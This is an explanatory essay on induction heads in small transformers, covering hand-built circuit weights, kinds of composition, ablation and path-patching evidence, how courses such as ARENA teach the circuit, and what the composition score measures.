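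$$W_{QK}^a = 100 \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0 \\ 1&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&1&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^a = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0 \\ 1&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&1&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head copies the current-token dimensions at the source into the previous-token dimensions at the destination:

$$W_V^a = \begin{pmatrix} I \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O^a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

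After layer 0, the stream holds these vectors:

| Position | Token | Current-token dimensions | Previous-token dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | B | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Head $b$ is the induction head. Its queries read the current token, its keys read the previous token, and a match scores 5:

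$$W_Q^b = 5\begin{pmatrix} I \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K^b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^b = 5\begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its values read the current token at the source, and its output matrix doubles them:

$$W_V^b = \begin{pmatrix} I \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O^b = 2\begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^b = 2\begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

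At the last position, the query is $(5, 0, 0)$. The only key that matches is the one at B, where the previous token was A, so the five scores are 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0. The attention on B is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4} \approx 0.97$$

and each of the other four positions gets about 0.007. Doubling and adding the results to the stream gives logits of about 1.95 for B, 1.03 for A and 0.01 for C. Nearly all of A's logit comes from the direct path, since A is the current token. If head $a$ is deleted, every score becomes 0 and the attention spreads evenly. The logits are then 1.8 for A and 0.4 each for B and C, and the model wrongly predicts A.

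Three products show which kind of composition the circuit uses:

$$\underbrace{W_{OV}^a W_{QK}^b}_{\text{Q}} = 0, \qquad \underbrace{W_{QK}^b (W_{OV}^a)^T}_{\text{K}} = 5\begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \underbrace{W_{OV}^a W_{OV}^b}_{\text{V}} = 0$$

Only the K-composition product is nonzero. Between tokens it is 5 times the identity, so each token matches itself and nothing else. (The composition score, covered later, measures the size of such products.)

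The circuit has two weaknesses that a trained model must avoid. First, a match score of 5 is enough for five positions, but with 1,024 positions and one match, B would get only 13 per cent of the attention. Second, when nothing matches, as at the first C, the head spreads its attention evenly and adds 0.5 to every letter's logit. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token when nothing matches, and do nothing. In this circuit, an extra dimension could give BOS a fixed score of 2.5. BOS would then take 80 per cent of the attention at the first C, and B's share at the end would fall from 97 to 91 per cent.

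The circuit can work even when tokens share dimensions. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation* includes a short program that computes the same attention pattern for six random vectors of 768 numbers, repeated three times. The vectors' entries are between 0 and 1, so two different vectors have a dot product of about 192, while a vector's product with itself is about 256. After the softmax, this gap of about 64 produces the pattern expected of an induction head. One head per layer is also enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a model of that size, without MLPs, to recall which label followed an item earlier in the text.

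### Copying a position instead of a token

Q-composition can also produce induction. At the second A, a layer-0 head attends to the first A and copies its position, rather than its token, into spare dimensions of the residual stream. The layer-1 head builds its query from this position, shifted forward by one, and attends to the token there. Elhage and colleagues call this pointer arithmetic because the model uses the position as an address. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set out both designs step by step to compare the Q-composition version with a model of how people recall lists of words.

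| | K-composition design | Q-composition design |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-0 head attends to | The previous position | An earlier copy of the current token |
| Layer-0 head copies | The token there | The position there |
| Layer-1 query | Current token | Copied position, shifted by one |
| Layer-1 key | Previous token | Source's own position |
| Shift by one happens in | The layer-0 attention pattern | The layer-1 QK matrix |

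To make the shift linear, describe position $i$ by a point on a circle, $p_i = (\cos i\theta, \sin i\theta)$. Moving forward one position is then a rotation by $\theta$:

$$p_i R = p_{i+1}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

For the text BOS A B C A, take $\theta = 72°$, which spaces the five positions evenly around the circle. The stream now has seven dimensions: three for the token, two for its position and two for a copied position. In blocks of those sizes, the four matrices are:

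$$W_{QK}^a = \begin{pmatrix} 10I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -5I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$W_{QK}^b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5R & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^b = \begin{pmatrix} 2I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The $-5I$ in head $a$ is necessary because the second A matches itself as well as the first A. This term lowers the score of the current position, so 99.98 per cent of the attention goes to the first A. Head $a$ copies $p_1$, and head $b$ rotates it to $p_2$, the position of B. Head $b$ then gives B 0.94 of its attention, and the logits are about 1.88 for B, 1.06 for A and 0.06 for C. The rest of the attention goes mainly to the positions on either side of B, which are closest to it on the circle. This becomes a serious problem in a longer text, because one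 turn spread over 1,024 positions puts neighbours only a third of a degree apart, and a single pair of numbers could hardly separate them.

In the written exercises on Transformer Circuits Thread, students construct both designs. The pointer version has six parts, including matching tokens by content, avoiding the current position and using a rotation to attend one position back. Students then copy the eight largest dimensions of the position vector, which are four pairs of sines and cosines, and rotate them forwards. The K-composition version is a single question at the end, introduced as the alternative for models in which the pointer version cannot work.

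Whether this works depends on how the model represents position. A layer-0 head can copy a position only if its value matrix can read it from the residual stream. Position is in the stream in GPT-2 small and `attn-only-2l`, but not in the ARENA checkpoint. Rotary attention, which many newer models use, rotates each head's queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so it keeps position out of the values, as in the ARENA checkpoint. A deeper model with rotary attention might compute positions and write them to the stream, but that would take an extra layer before the copying could begin.

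GPT-2 small learns its position vectors, so they may not lie on circles. The design works there only to the extent that a single linear map takes each position vector to the next. Olsson and colleagues still saw evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2, alongside the more basic K-composition form.

### One head feeding both queries and keys

The definitions are harder to apply when the same earlier head feeds both the query and the key of an attention score. This happens in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. In an ordinary model, an induction head's query can come from the current token's embedding, but here that token is masked and every masked position has the same embedding, so the query has to come from neighbouring tokens.

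Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained attention-only models of this kind and found layer-0 heads that copy the token to the left or right of each position. An induction head in layer 1 compares the neighbour of the mask with the neighbour of each possible source. Catruna and Radoi split this head's scores into terms in six models, after removing LayerNorm. The term with the same layer-0 head on both sides added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score for the correct source, and every other term added less than 2.4.

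The six-dimensional circuit can be adapted to show why this complicates measurement. Put a masked token with a zero embedding after the last A, and let the queries of head $b$ read the previous-token dimensions:

$$W_{QK}^b = 5\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}$$

The previous token is A both at the mask and at B, so B again scores 5. (The mask also matches itself, but its value is zero, so this only roughly halves the output.) Removing head $a$'s output from either the queries or the keys lowers B's score to 0. A student who tested each separately would credit Q- and K-composition with 5 each, although the whole score is 5. The term is a product of the two contributions, so it cannot be divided between them.

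Catruna and Radoi saw something similar when they disabled the left-neighbour and right-neighbour heads separately. In one two-layer model, repetition raised the log probability of the correct token by 3.59. Disabling the left-neighbour head reduced this gain by 2.10, and disabling the right-neighbour head reduced it by 2.11. These reductions add up to 4.21, more than the gain itself, because both heads help the same induction heads find the source, so losing either disrupts much of the same copying.

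Ordinary language models can also have terms with composition on both sides, though the two sides may use different heads. If "New York Times" appears early in a text and "New York" appears later, a head could match the token before the second "York" with the token two places before "Times", and so find a match longer than one token. Elhage and colleagues expected such a term in some two-layer models that had developed a head attending slightly further back than the previous token.

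### Information that arrives through another component

Composition can happen without bringing in information from another position. A layer-0 head that attends to its own position writes a transformed copy of the current token, which a layer-1 head can read along with the original embedding. If the layer-1 head reads this copy through its queries, that is Q-composition by definition, even though the query still contains only information from the current token.

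Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, found that such copies matter in a trained model with two layers of eight heads. To test an explanation, they kept the real text on the paths that were important under that explanation and fed a different text through the others. A path runs from an input token through particular heads to the output, so they could replace the input to a head's queries without changing its keys or values. They compared the resulting loss on web text with the original model's. An explanation scored 100 per cent if the loss was the same on every example, and 0 if it did no better than an explanation in which the induction heads were irrelevant.

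They began with the textbook circuit, in which the queries and values of the induction heads read embeddings directly and the keys read the previous-token head. It scored 28.2 per cent. The researchers then added paths on which the tokens reached the induction heads through other layer-0 heads:

| Part of the explanation | Textbook paths only | With paths through other layer-0 heads |
|---|---|---|
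| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

Allowing matches of up to three tokens raised the combined score to 55.2 per cent. One of the induction heads also seemed to copy tokens that often recur, whatever came before them, and including the paths for this raised the score to 73.5 per cent. These heads do other things on ordinary text too, so the remaining gap does not mean that the textbook circuit is wrong. But the circuit is far from a complete account of even a two-layer attention-only model, and students should not assume that every Q-composition term they find moves information between positions.

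With three layers, an earlier head's output can also reach a later head through one between them. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes out the residual stream after two successive heads, each attending to a single position. The stream has eight parts, which form four pairs, each a token embedding and a position embedding. One pair belongs to the destination, each head adds the pair from the position it attends to, and the last pair has passed through both heads. A third head could use any of the eight parts in its queries or keys.

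Extend the hand-built stream to nine dimensions. Head $a$ writes to dimensions 4 to 6, head $b$ copies those into dimensions 7 to 9 at another position, and the keys of a layer-2 head $c$ read only dimensions 7 to 9. The product for heads $a$ and $c$ is zero, but the product along the whole path is not:

$$W_{OV}^a (W_{QK}^c)^T = 0, \qquad W_{OV}^a \, W_{OV}^b \, (W_{QK}^c)^T \neq 0$$

Head $c$ therefore has no direct K-composition with head $a$, although its attention depends on what $a$ wrote. Naming each step makes the path clearer. Heads $a$ and $b$ form a virtual head by V-composition, and $c$ reads the result by K-composition. A student who checks only the product for $a$ and $c$ would conclude that they are unconnected.

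## How courses lead students to the circuit in a two-layer model

ARENA teaches this circuit in notebook 1.2, "Intro to Mech Interp", which has four parts. In the first two, students learn to use TransformerLens and find induction heads from their attention patterns. In the third, they remove heads and measure how much worse the model does, and in the fourth, they check the explanation against the weights. The hand-built six-dimensional circuit is useful alongside these steps because anyone can work out by hand what each step should give if the explanation is right.

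### What the checkpoint leaves out

The ARENA checkpoint has no MLPs, no LayerNorm and no position information in its values. Each omission removes a different difficulty.

Without MLPs, every route from an input token to a logit passes only through attention patterns and fixed matrices, so a student can multiply the matrices along the route. With no MLP outputs to read, a layer-1 head reads only the token embedding, the outputs of the 12 layer-0 heads and, in its queries and keys, the position vector.

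LayerNorm would make these parts depend on each other. Suppose the residual stream at some position is the sum of two equally large parts at right angles. If a student removes one, the standard deviation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and LayerNorm makes the other part 41 per cent larger than before. An experiment on one head would therefore change what later layers read from everything else. The checkpoint has no LayerNorm, so the remaining parts stay the same.

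Keeping position out of the values rules out the Q-composition design for induction and leaves students only the K-composition design. Elhage and colleagues also kept position out of the values in their models by adding sinusoidal position vectors just before computing queries and keys. Their models were more complex than the students' because the researchers kept LayerNorm. They absorbed its fixed parts into neighbouring weights and treated the remaining division as a factor that varies between inputs.

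### From attention patterns to ablation

Students first compare the model's loss on the first and second copies of a random block. A lower loss on the second copy shows only that the model uses the prompt. In arena-in-12-weeks, the claim that a previous-token head and an induction head cause the improvement is a separate hypothesis that needs evidence from inside the model.

The attention patterns are the quickest source of such evidence. Students learn to recognise four of them, shown here for a destination $i$ and a block of $N$ tokens:

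| Pattern | Source attended to | Appearance in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | $i$ | Main diagonal |
| Previous token | $i-1$ | Stripe just below the diagonal |
| First token | 0 | Bright first column |
| Induction | $i-(N-1)$, in the second copy only | Stripe further below the diagonal |

Students then write code for the induction score and rank all 24 heads by it, which picks out heads 1.4 and 1.10. Head 0.7 shows the previous-token stripe. In a short example from arena-in-12-weeks, students calculate head 1.4's attention pattern from its queries and keys for a prompt, then compare the result with the pattern recorded from the model. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the student has probably mixed up sources and destinations or left out the scaling, and it is better to find out before the longer calculations on the weights.

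In the third part, students learn to use hooks, which are functions that TransformerLens runs at a chosen point in the model's computation. A hook can read the numbers there or replace them. Students ablate a head by using a hook to set its output to zero, then measure the loss on the second copy again. arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box* recommends comparing the intact model's loss, the loss without the suspected induction head, and the loss without a head that has a low induction score. The last one shows how much damage to expect from removing any head.

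The previous-token head belongs in this test too, although its own induction score is low. In the hand-built circuit, head $a$ is the previous-token head and head $b$ the induction head. On the text BOS A B C A, where the correct next token is B, removing each of them has these effects:

| Model | Probability of B | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Without head $a$ | 0.17 | 1.80 |
| Without head $b$ | 0.21 | 1.55 |

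Removing the previous-token head, $a$, does more damage than removing the induction head, $b$. Without the previous-token information from head $a$, head $b$ spreads its attention evenly and promotes A more than B, because A appears twice in the text. Removing head $b$ as well would prevent this error.

Students also learn direct logit attribution, which measures how much each head's output adds directly to the logit of the correct token. In the hand-built circuit, head $b$ adds 1.95 to the logit of B and head $a$ adds nothing, because it writes to dimensions that the unembedding ignores. In the checkpoint, only the unembedding reads the output of a layer-1 head, so ablating the head by setting its output to zero changes the logits by exactly the amount that attribution gives. For a layer-0 head, any difference between attribution and ablation is the head's effect through layer 1. Students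 can therefore tell, before looking at any weights, that a head with little attribution but a large ablation effect must be working through other heads.

Setting a head's output to zero is a crude test, since the later layers may never have received such an input in training. An alternative is to replace the output with what the head computes on unrelated text. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* did this for the two induction heads of a similar model with two layers of eight heads. The test used web text, cut off after tokens where induction often helps. The loss rose by a third, from 0.160 to 0.213. The effect would probably be larger on repeated random tokens, where only the repetition helps predict the next token.

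### Reading the circuit from the weights

Ablation shows that a head matters on the text tested, but not how it works. In the fourth part of the notebook, students use the weights to check each step of the explanation. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, a study guide to the notebook, divides this into three checks. The QK circuit should favour the source that the head is supposed to attend to, the OV circuit should write what the head is supposed to copy, and the later head should be able to read what the earlier head wrote.

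Students begin with copying. They form the full OV circuits of 1.4 and 1.10, each a matrix with 50,278 rows and columns that they keep in factored form, and show that these circuits copy. On repeated text both heads attend to the same source, and the model adds up their outputs, so it also makes sense to test the sum of the two circuits. Two heads can copy together even if neither does so alone. Take two heads with these full OV circuits for three tokens:

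$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

No token raises its own logit most in either of the first two matrices, but every token does in their sum, because the correct entries add up while the two heads' errors fall on different tokens. If one head attends to the source less than half as much as the other, the stronger head's errors exceed the summed correct entries and the pair no longer copies. A student who tests the sum should therefore check that the two heads attend to the source about equally.

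Next, students show that 0.7 attends one position back. Position vectors enter the queries and keys directly, so they can calculate this pattern without any text. If $P$ is the matrix whose rows are the position vectors, the calculation is:

$$A^{0.7} \approx \text{softmax}\left(\frac{P \, W_{QK}^{0.7} \, P^T}{\sqrt{64}} + M\right)$$

The result is approximate because it leaves out the terms that involve tokens, which can matter. In the model from *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the previous-token head sometimes attends to the current token or to the start of the text instead, so the calculated pattern is worth comparing with one from real text.

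How can a fixed matrix pick out the previous position from anywhere in a text? Elhage and colleagues explain this for position vectors made of sines and cosines. With $p_i = (\cos i\theta, \sin i\theta)$ and the rotation $R$ that moves a position forward by one, a head can use the inverse rotation as its QK matrix:

$$p_i R^{-1} p_j^T = \cos\big((i-1-j)\theta\big)$$

This score is highest when $j = i-1$. As in the Q-composition design, a pair of numbers with a small angle barely separates neighbouring positions. With a large angle, the score soon repeats, and at $\theta = 90°$, for example, it returns to 1 every four positions. Adding the scores from several pairs with different angles gives one sharp peak.

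Students then split the attention scores of the induction heads by query and key component. Each side consists of the embedding, the outputs of the 12 layer-0 heads, and now also the position vector, which this model adds again in layer 1. With 14 parts on each side, the score is a sum of 196 terms. Unlike the previous two calculations, this one needs a prompt, because the outputs of the layer-0 heads depend on the text. A repeated random block is the natural choice.

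Adding the same amount to every source's score doesn't change the attention, so students should judge a term by how much it varies across the sources available to one destination, not by its size. According to the explanation, the important term has the token embedding in the query and the output of head 0.7 in the key.

That term can be tested on the whole vocabulary. With 0.7 as the earlier head and either 1.4 or 1.10 as head $b$, students form the following product:

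$$W_E \, W_{QK}^b \, (W_{OV}^{0.7})^T \, W_E^T$$

Each row stands for the current token, and each column for the token just before a possible source. If the term does what the explanation requires, the largest entry in each row is on the diagonal, so "Michael" attends most to the token that followed an earlier "Michael". This holds for every token in the hand-built circuit. As with the full QK circuit, students should compare entries along a row, not down a column.

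Finally, students calculate composition scores, which measure how strongly the weights of two heads connect. Each of the 144 pairs of a layer-0 and a layer-1 head has three scores. If the explanation is right, the K-composition score should be high between head 0.7 and each of the two induction heads. By this stage, students already know which heads belong to the circuit, so they use the scores to confirm what they have found by other means, which is easier than using them to find an unknown circuit.

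The way ARENA's exercises are made helps explain this order. As *How ARENA course material gets made* describes, the author usually starts from an existing notebook or paper, reproduces the main results, and turns the code into exercises that each test one idea. Places where the author got stuck often become hints, and each section should end with a plot or some model output. Several sections of the chapter on transformers started as notebooks by Neel Nanda. This method makes a long argument manageable, but it also means the exercises have known answers, so students get little practice in noticing that an explanation is wrong.

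### Where other courses stop

Many students who learn about induction heads never multiply any weight matrices. The weekly plan in arena-in-12-weeks requires only the first two parts of the ARENA notebook. *Opening the box* describes the work on QK and OV circuits as "demanding stretch work" and advises students to learn caching and hooks first. A student can therefore complete the week and correctly identify an induction head without learning why its keys match its queries.

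A class at Northeastern University stops at a similar point. In *Induction*, Demidov and Goswami (2024) explain the QK and OV circuits and the three kinds of composition in a sentence or two each. They provide a notebook in which students enter their own text and identify a small model's induction head from its attention patterns, but no exercise on weights. Their introductory explanation also attributes the work of the whole circuit to the previous-token head, which it describes as searching for an earlier "cat" and recalling that "sat" came next. The previous-token head only records, at "sat", that "cat" came before it.

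Demidov and Goswami spend more time on how the circuit forms in training, which the ARENA notebook does not require students to study. They describe an experiment in which Aditya Singh, Ted Moskovitz, Andrew Saxe and others trained a model to recall the labels of handwritten characters. The researchers held parts of the model's computation fixed during training to test which parts cause the sudden drop in loss when induction heads appear. They grouped the steps into attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching queries with keys, and copying the label to the output.

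Demidov and Goswami recommend a walkthrough by Callum McDougall for the mathematics. His illustrated guide, *Induction heads*, has two versions. The shorter one focuses on intuitions, and the longer one adds the mathematical details and some advice on reverse-engineering the circuit in a real model.

The exercises on Transformer Circuits Thread have students write a head's weights by hand, whereas ARENA's have them find the circuit in a trained model. Writing the weights teaches students exactly what the circuit requires, but they don't see a trained head that does several things at once or does one of them imperfectly. The two kinds of exercise work well together because a student who has built an induction head knows what to look for in the ARENA checkpoint.

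Jacob Hilton's *Deep Learning Curriculum* includes an exercise on finding induction heads in GPT-2. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a learner reports that the exercise took around eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material, which explained the topic and supplied useful code. So ARENA's approach also reaches people taking other courses.

### ARENA's changes in 2026

*New ARENA material*, an announcement from just before 1 March 2026, introduced a fourth ARENA chapter, "Alignment Science". Its five exercise sets cover models that misbehave after narrow training, how to tell misbehaviour from incompetence, reasoning models, model personas, and AI agents that test other models. All five were available by August, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), which still lists notebook 1.2 in its old place.

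The interpretability chapter changed too. Students can now train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, and build attribution graphs. The nodes of an attribution graph are features, which are directions in the activations that tend to have a recognisable meaning, and the edges show how strongly one feature affects another. Students first write the code themselves, adding hooks, running backward passes to get the gradient between each pair of nodes, and pruning the graph to its important parts. They then learn to use circuit-tracer, a library that does the same work.

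An attribution graph describes what a model does on one prompt. It can include parts of a model that the two-layer checkpoint lacks, but unlike the product of weight matrices for heads 0.7 and 1.4, it does not establish a rule for all tokens, so the new exercises do not replace the old ones. *New ARENA material* recommends notebook 1.1, in which students build a transformer, as preparation for all the new sets, and describes notebook 1.2 as useful groundwork for some of them.

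Earlier versions of the course recommended working without GitHub Copilot, partly because students need to understand the exact matrix multiplications in attention. The announcement now leans towards more people using language models to get through the material faster and doing only the exercises that seem worthwhile, though it says some of the old reasoning still holds. The weight calculations in notebook 1.2 are good candidates for doing by hand because they are almost entirely matrix products. A student who lets a model write them can get the expected plot without knowing why one matrix is transposed and another is not.

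The announcement also gives reasons to take a course even though a coding agent can reproduce a paper. One is that the exercises draw attention to how this kind of research fails. For example, in the set on models that misbehave after narrow training, students have to find out why an experiment does not work. Notebook 1.2 would benefit from a similar exercise, such as one on a head that has a high induction score on one block length and fails on another.

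### The research behind the lesson

Most of the notebook's weight analysis comes from Elhage and colleagues' work on a two-layer model they trained, with 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head. Unlike the students, they first measured composition between every pair of heads, and found K-composition between one layer-0 head and several layer-1 heads. A software bug affected this measurement, but the main K-composition remained after they corrected it. They then looked at where these heads attend. The layer-0 head attends mostly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back.

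To examine the layer-1 heads, they used value-weighted attention patterns, which multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the source. This corrects for heads that attend somewhere by default when they find no match. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on another token, whose value vector has length 2. In the ordinary pattern, the first token looks more important. But the weighted values are 0.08 and 0.4, so most of what the head moves comes from the other token.

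The heads often attended to an earlier copy of the next token in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, for example within the names "Dursley" and "Potters". Elhage and colleagues did not consider one well-known paragraph strong evidence, so they also tested random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right earlier tokens.

Elhage and colleagues then checked this explanation against the weights. If the explanation is right, the OV circuit of each induction head should copy, and its K-composition with the previous-token head should match equal tokens. They tested both using eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue of the K-composition matrix means that when a mixture of tokens forms the query, the head gives a higher score to sources that follow the same mixture. They plotted every head by how positive its two sets of eigenvalues were, and all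 the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are positive.

They themselves pointed out that this argument might be circular, because they had picked these heads for their large K-composition and the check partly depends on the same K-composition. They replied that a large K-composition need not be positive. The hand-built circuit confirms this. Reversing the sign of $W_K^b$ changes the K-composition product from 5 times the identity to −5 times the identity, which leaves any measure based on the product's size unchanged. But all three nonzero eigenvalues become negative, and the head's attention to B falls from 97 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent, because the reversal lowers the attention score of the source the head should attend to.

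The reply is convincing here, and even more so for the OV circuits. The heads were chosen by their K-composition, without using the OV circuits, whose eigenvalues could have had any sign. Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee copying for every token, so the diagonal tests in the ARENA notebook are a useful addition.

Elhage and colleagues had ignored virtual heads, the pairs of heads that compose through their values, because no single pair seemed important. But the model has 144 pairs, and their small effects could add up to a large one. Their term-importance analysis measured how much each kind of path contributes to the model's predictions by running the model repeatedly with frozen attention patterns. All the pairs together made little difference. The method extends to deeper models with little extra computation, because each further run adds all the paths through one more head, even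 though the number of such paths grows exponentially.

They also divided the contributions of individual heads by layer and concluded that the layer-1 heads were the most worth studying. But the experiment measured only what each head adds to the logits, so it doesn't show that layer 0 is unimportant. The attention patterns stayed frozen throughout, so the induction heads kept attending to the right sources even in runs that left out the output of the previous-token head. In the hand-built circuit, head $a$ would score zero on this measure, although removing it does more damage than removing head $b$.

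### Longer matches and redundant heads

Even small trained models do more than the minimal circuit requires. Induction heads can match more than one token, as in the "New York Times" example. Two induction heads in Anthropic's model rely on a second layer-0 head that attends to the last several tokens.

Longer matches help most when a token has appeared with different continuations. For example, a text might contain X A B, later Y A C, and end in X A. A head that matches only the current token gives B and C the same score. If also matching the previous token adds 2 to B's score, B gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much attention as C, which is 88 per cent of the attention the two share.

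*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* found that the simple explanation recovers only 35 per cent of the induction heads' contribution to the model's loss, while a more general one recovers 89 per cent. Matches over several tokens account for part of the difference. When the researchers let the queries and keys use the last three tokens, rather than just the current and previous ones, the share recovered rose from 62 to 76 per cent.

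Another part comes from layer-0 heads that look more complicated than they are. Heads 0.2 and 0.5 in that model attend mainly to copies of the current token. For example, at one " Democratic" token, head 0.2 attends to all the earlier ones. A student might mistake this for the first step of the Q-composition design. But this model, like the ARENA checkpoint, doesn't add positional information to its values, so every copy of a token has the same value vector in layer 0. Attending to several copies therefore has the same effect as attending only to the current position.

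A token test that uses the raw embedding alone misses what these heads add to the induction heads' queries, but a student can allow for this without giving up the weight-based approach. If each head $h$ in a set $S$ attends only to copies of the current token, the query side of the token test becomes:

$$W_E\left(I + \sum_{h \in S} W_{OV}^h\right) W_{QK}^b \, (W_{OV}^a)^T \, W_E^T$$

The product still covers the whole vocabulary, but choosing the heads in $S$ requires attention patterns from real text, and the formula becomes less accurate the more those heads attend to anything else.

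## The composition score: what it measures and what it misses

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score, which ARENA students calculate last. It gives each possible connection between two heads a single number between 0 and 1 and needs no prompt, so it is convenient for searching through many pairs. But a high score can mean either that one head passes a lot of varied information to another or only that the two heads share a single strong direction.

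### The three formulas

Each kind of composition has its own matrix product. The composition score divides the size of that product by the sizes of the two matrices multiplied, using the Frobenius norm, written $\|M\|_F$, as the measure of size. For an earlier head $a$ and a later head $b$, the scores are:

$$\text{Q} = \frac{\|W_{OV}^a W_{QK}^b\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^a\|_F \, \|W_{QK}^b\|_F}, \qquad \text{K} = \frac{\|W_{OV}^a (W_{QK}^b)^T\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^a\|_F \, \|W_{QK}^b\|_F}, \qquad \text{V} = \frac{\|W_{OV}^a W_{OV}^b\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^a\|_F \, \|W_{OV}^b\|_F}$$

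The K-composition product here is the transpose of the one given earlier, so its norm is the same. The Q and K formulas differ only in that one transposes $W_{QK}^b$, which swaps its query and key sides. In the column notation of Elhage and colleagues, the transpose is in the Q formula instead. TransformerLens multiplies weights in the opposite order from the paper, according to the documentation for `transformer_lens.components`. A student who reverses the order of the matrices but leaves the transpose in the Q formula will swap the Q and K scores.

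In the six-dimensional hand-built circuit, $W_{OV}^a$ contains three ones, so its norm is $\sqrt{3}$. $W_{QK}^b$ contains three fives, and so does the K-composition product, so both have norm $5\sqrt{3}$:

$$\text{K} = \frac{5\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{3} \times 5\sqrt{3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58, \qquad \text{Q} = \text{V} = 0$$

The match strength of 5 cancels, as does any overall scaling of a head's matrices. The K score is only 0.58, even though the keys of head $b$ read everything that head $a$ writes, because head $a$ spreads its output over three directions.

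### A weighted average of squared cosines

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into parts that each read one direction and write one direction. Part $i$ of $W_{OV}^a$ writes along a unit vector $w_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$, its singular value. Part $j$ of the later head's matrix, whichever of the three the formula uses, reads along a unit vector $r_j$ with strength $\tau_j$. The $w_i$ are at right angles to each other, as are the $r_j$, and each set has at most 64 vectors in GPT-2 small.

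Multiplying the two decompositions gives a formula for the squared score, which Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use to explain its behaviour:

$$\text{score}^2 = \sum_i \sum_j p_i \, q_j \, (w_i \cdot r_j)^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad q_j = \frac{\tau_j^2}{\sum_k \tau_k^2}$$

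The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The $p_i$ sum to one, as do the $q_j$, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions head $a$ writes and the directions head $b$ reads, with the strongest directions weighted most.

In the hand-built circuit, head $a$ writes three directions of equal strength, and the keys of head $b$ read the same three. This gives nine pairs, each with weight 1/9. The cosine is 1 for three pairs and 0 for the other six, so the squared score is 1/3.

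### What unrelated heads score

Two heads that have nothing to do with each other will still score above 0, because directions in a finite space are rarely at exact right angles. The squared cosines between a unit vector and the $d$ axes of the stream always add up to 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. If the vector points in a random direction, no axis is special, so each squared cosine has an expected value of $1/d$. The same holds for every pair of directions in the formula when one head has a random orientation relative to the other. A weighted average of terms that all have the same expected value also has that expected value:

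$$E[\text{score}^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The baseline does not depend on the number of directions or their strengths. It is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, for the ARENA checkpoint and GPT-2 small, which both have 768 dimensions, and 0.044 for `attn-only-2l`, which has 512. For the hand-built circuit it is 0.41, not far below that circuit's score of 0.58. Students should therefore not compare raw scores from models of different widths.

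Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes, so a positive result means more composition than chance would produce. They report that most heads compose much less than random matrices do, which is possible because training does not orient heads at random. In the hand-built circuit, for instance, the Q and V scores are exactly 0.

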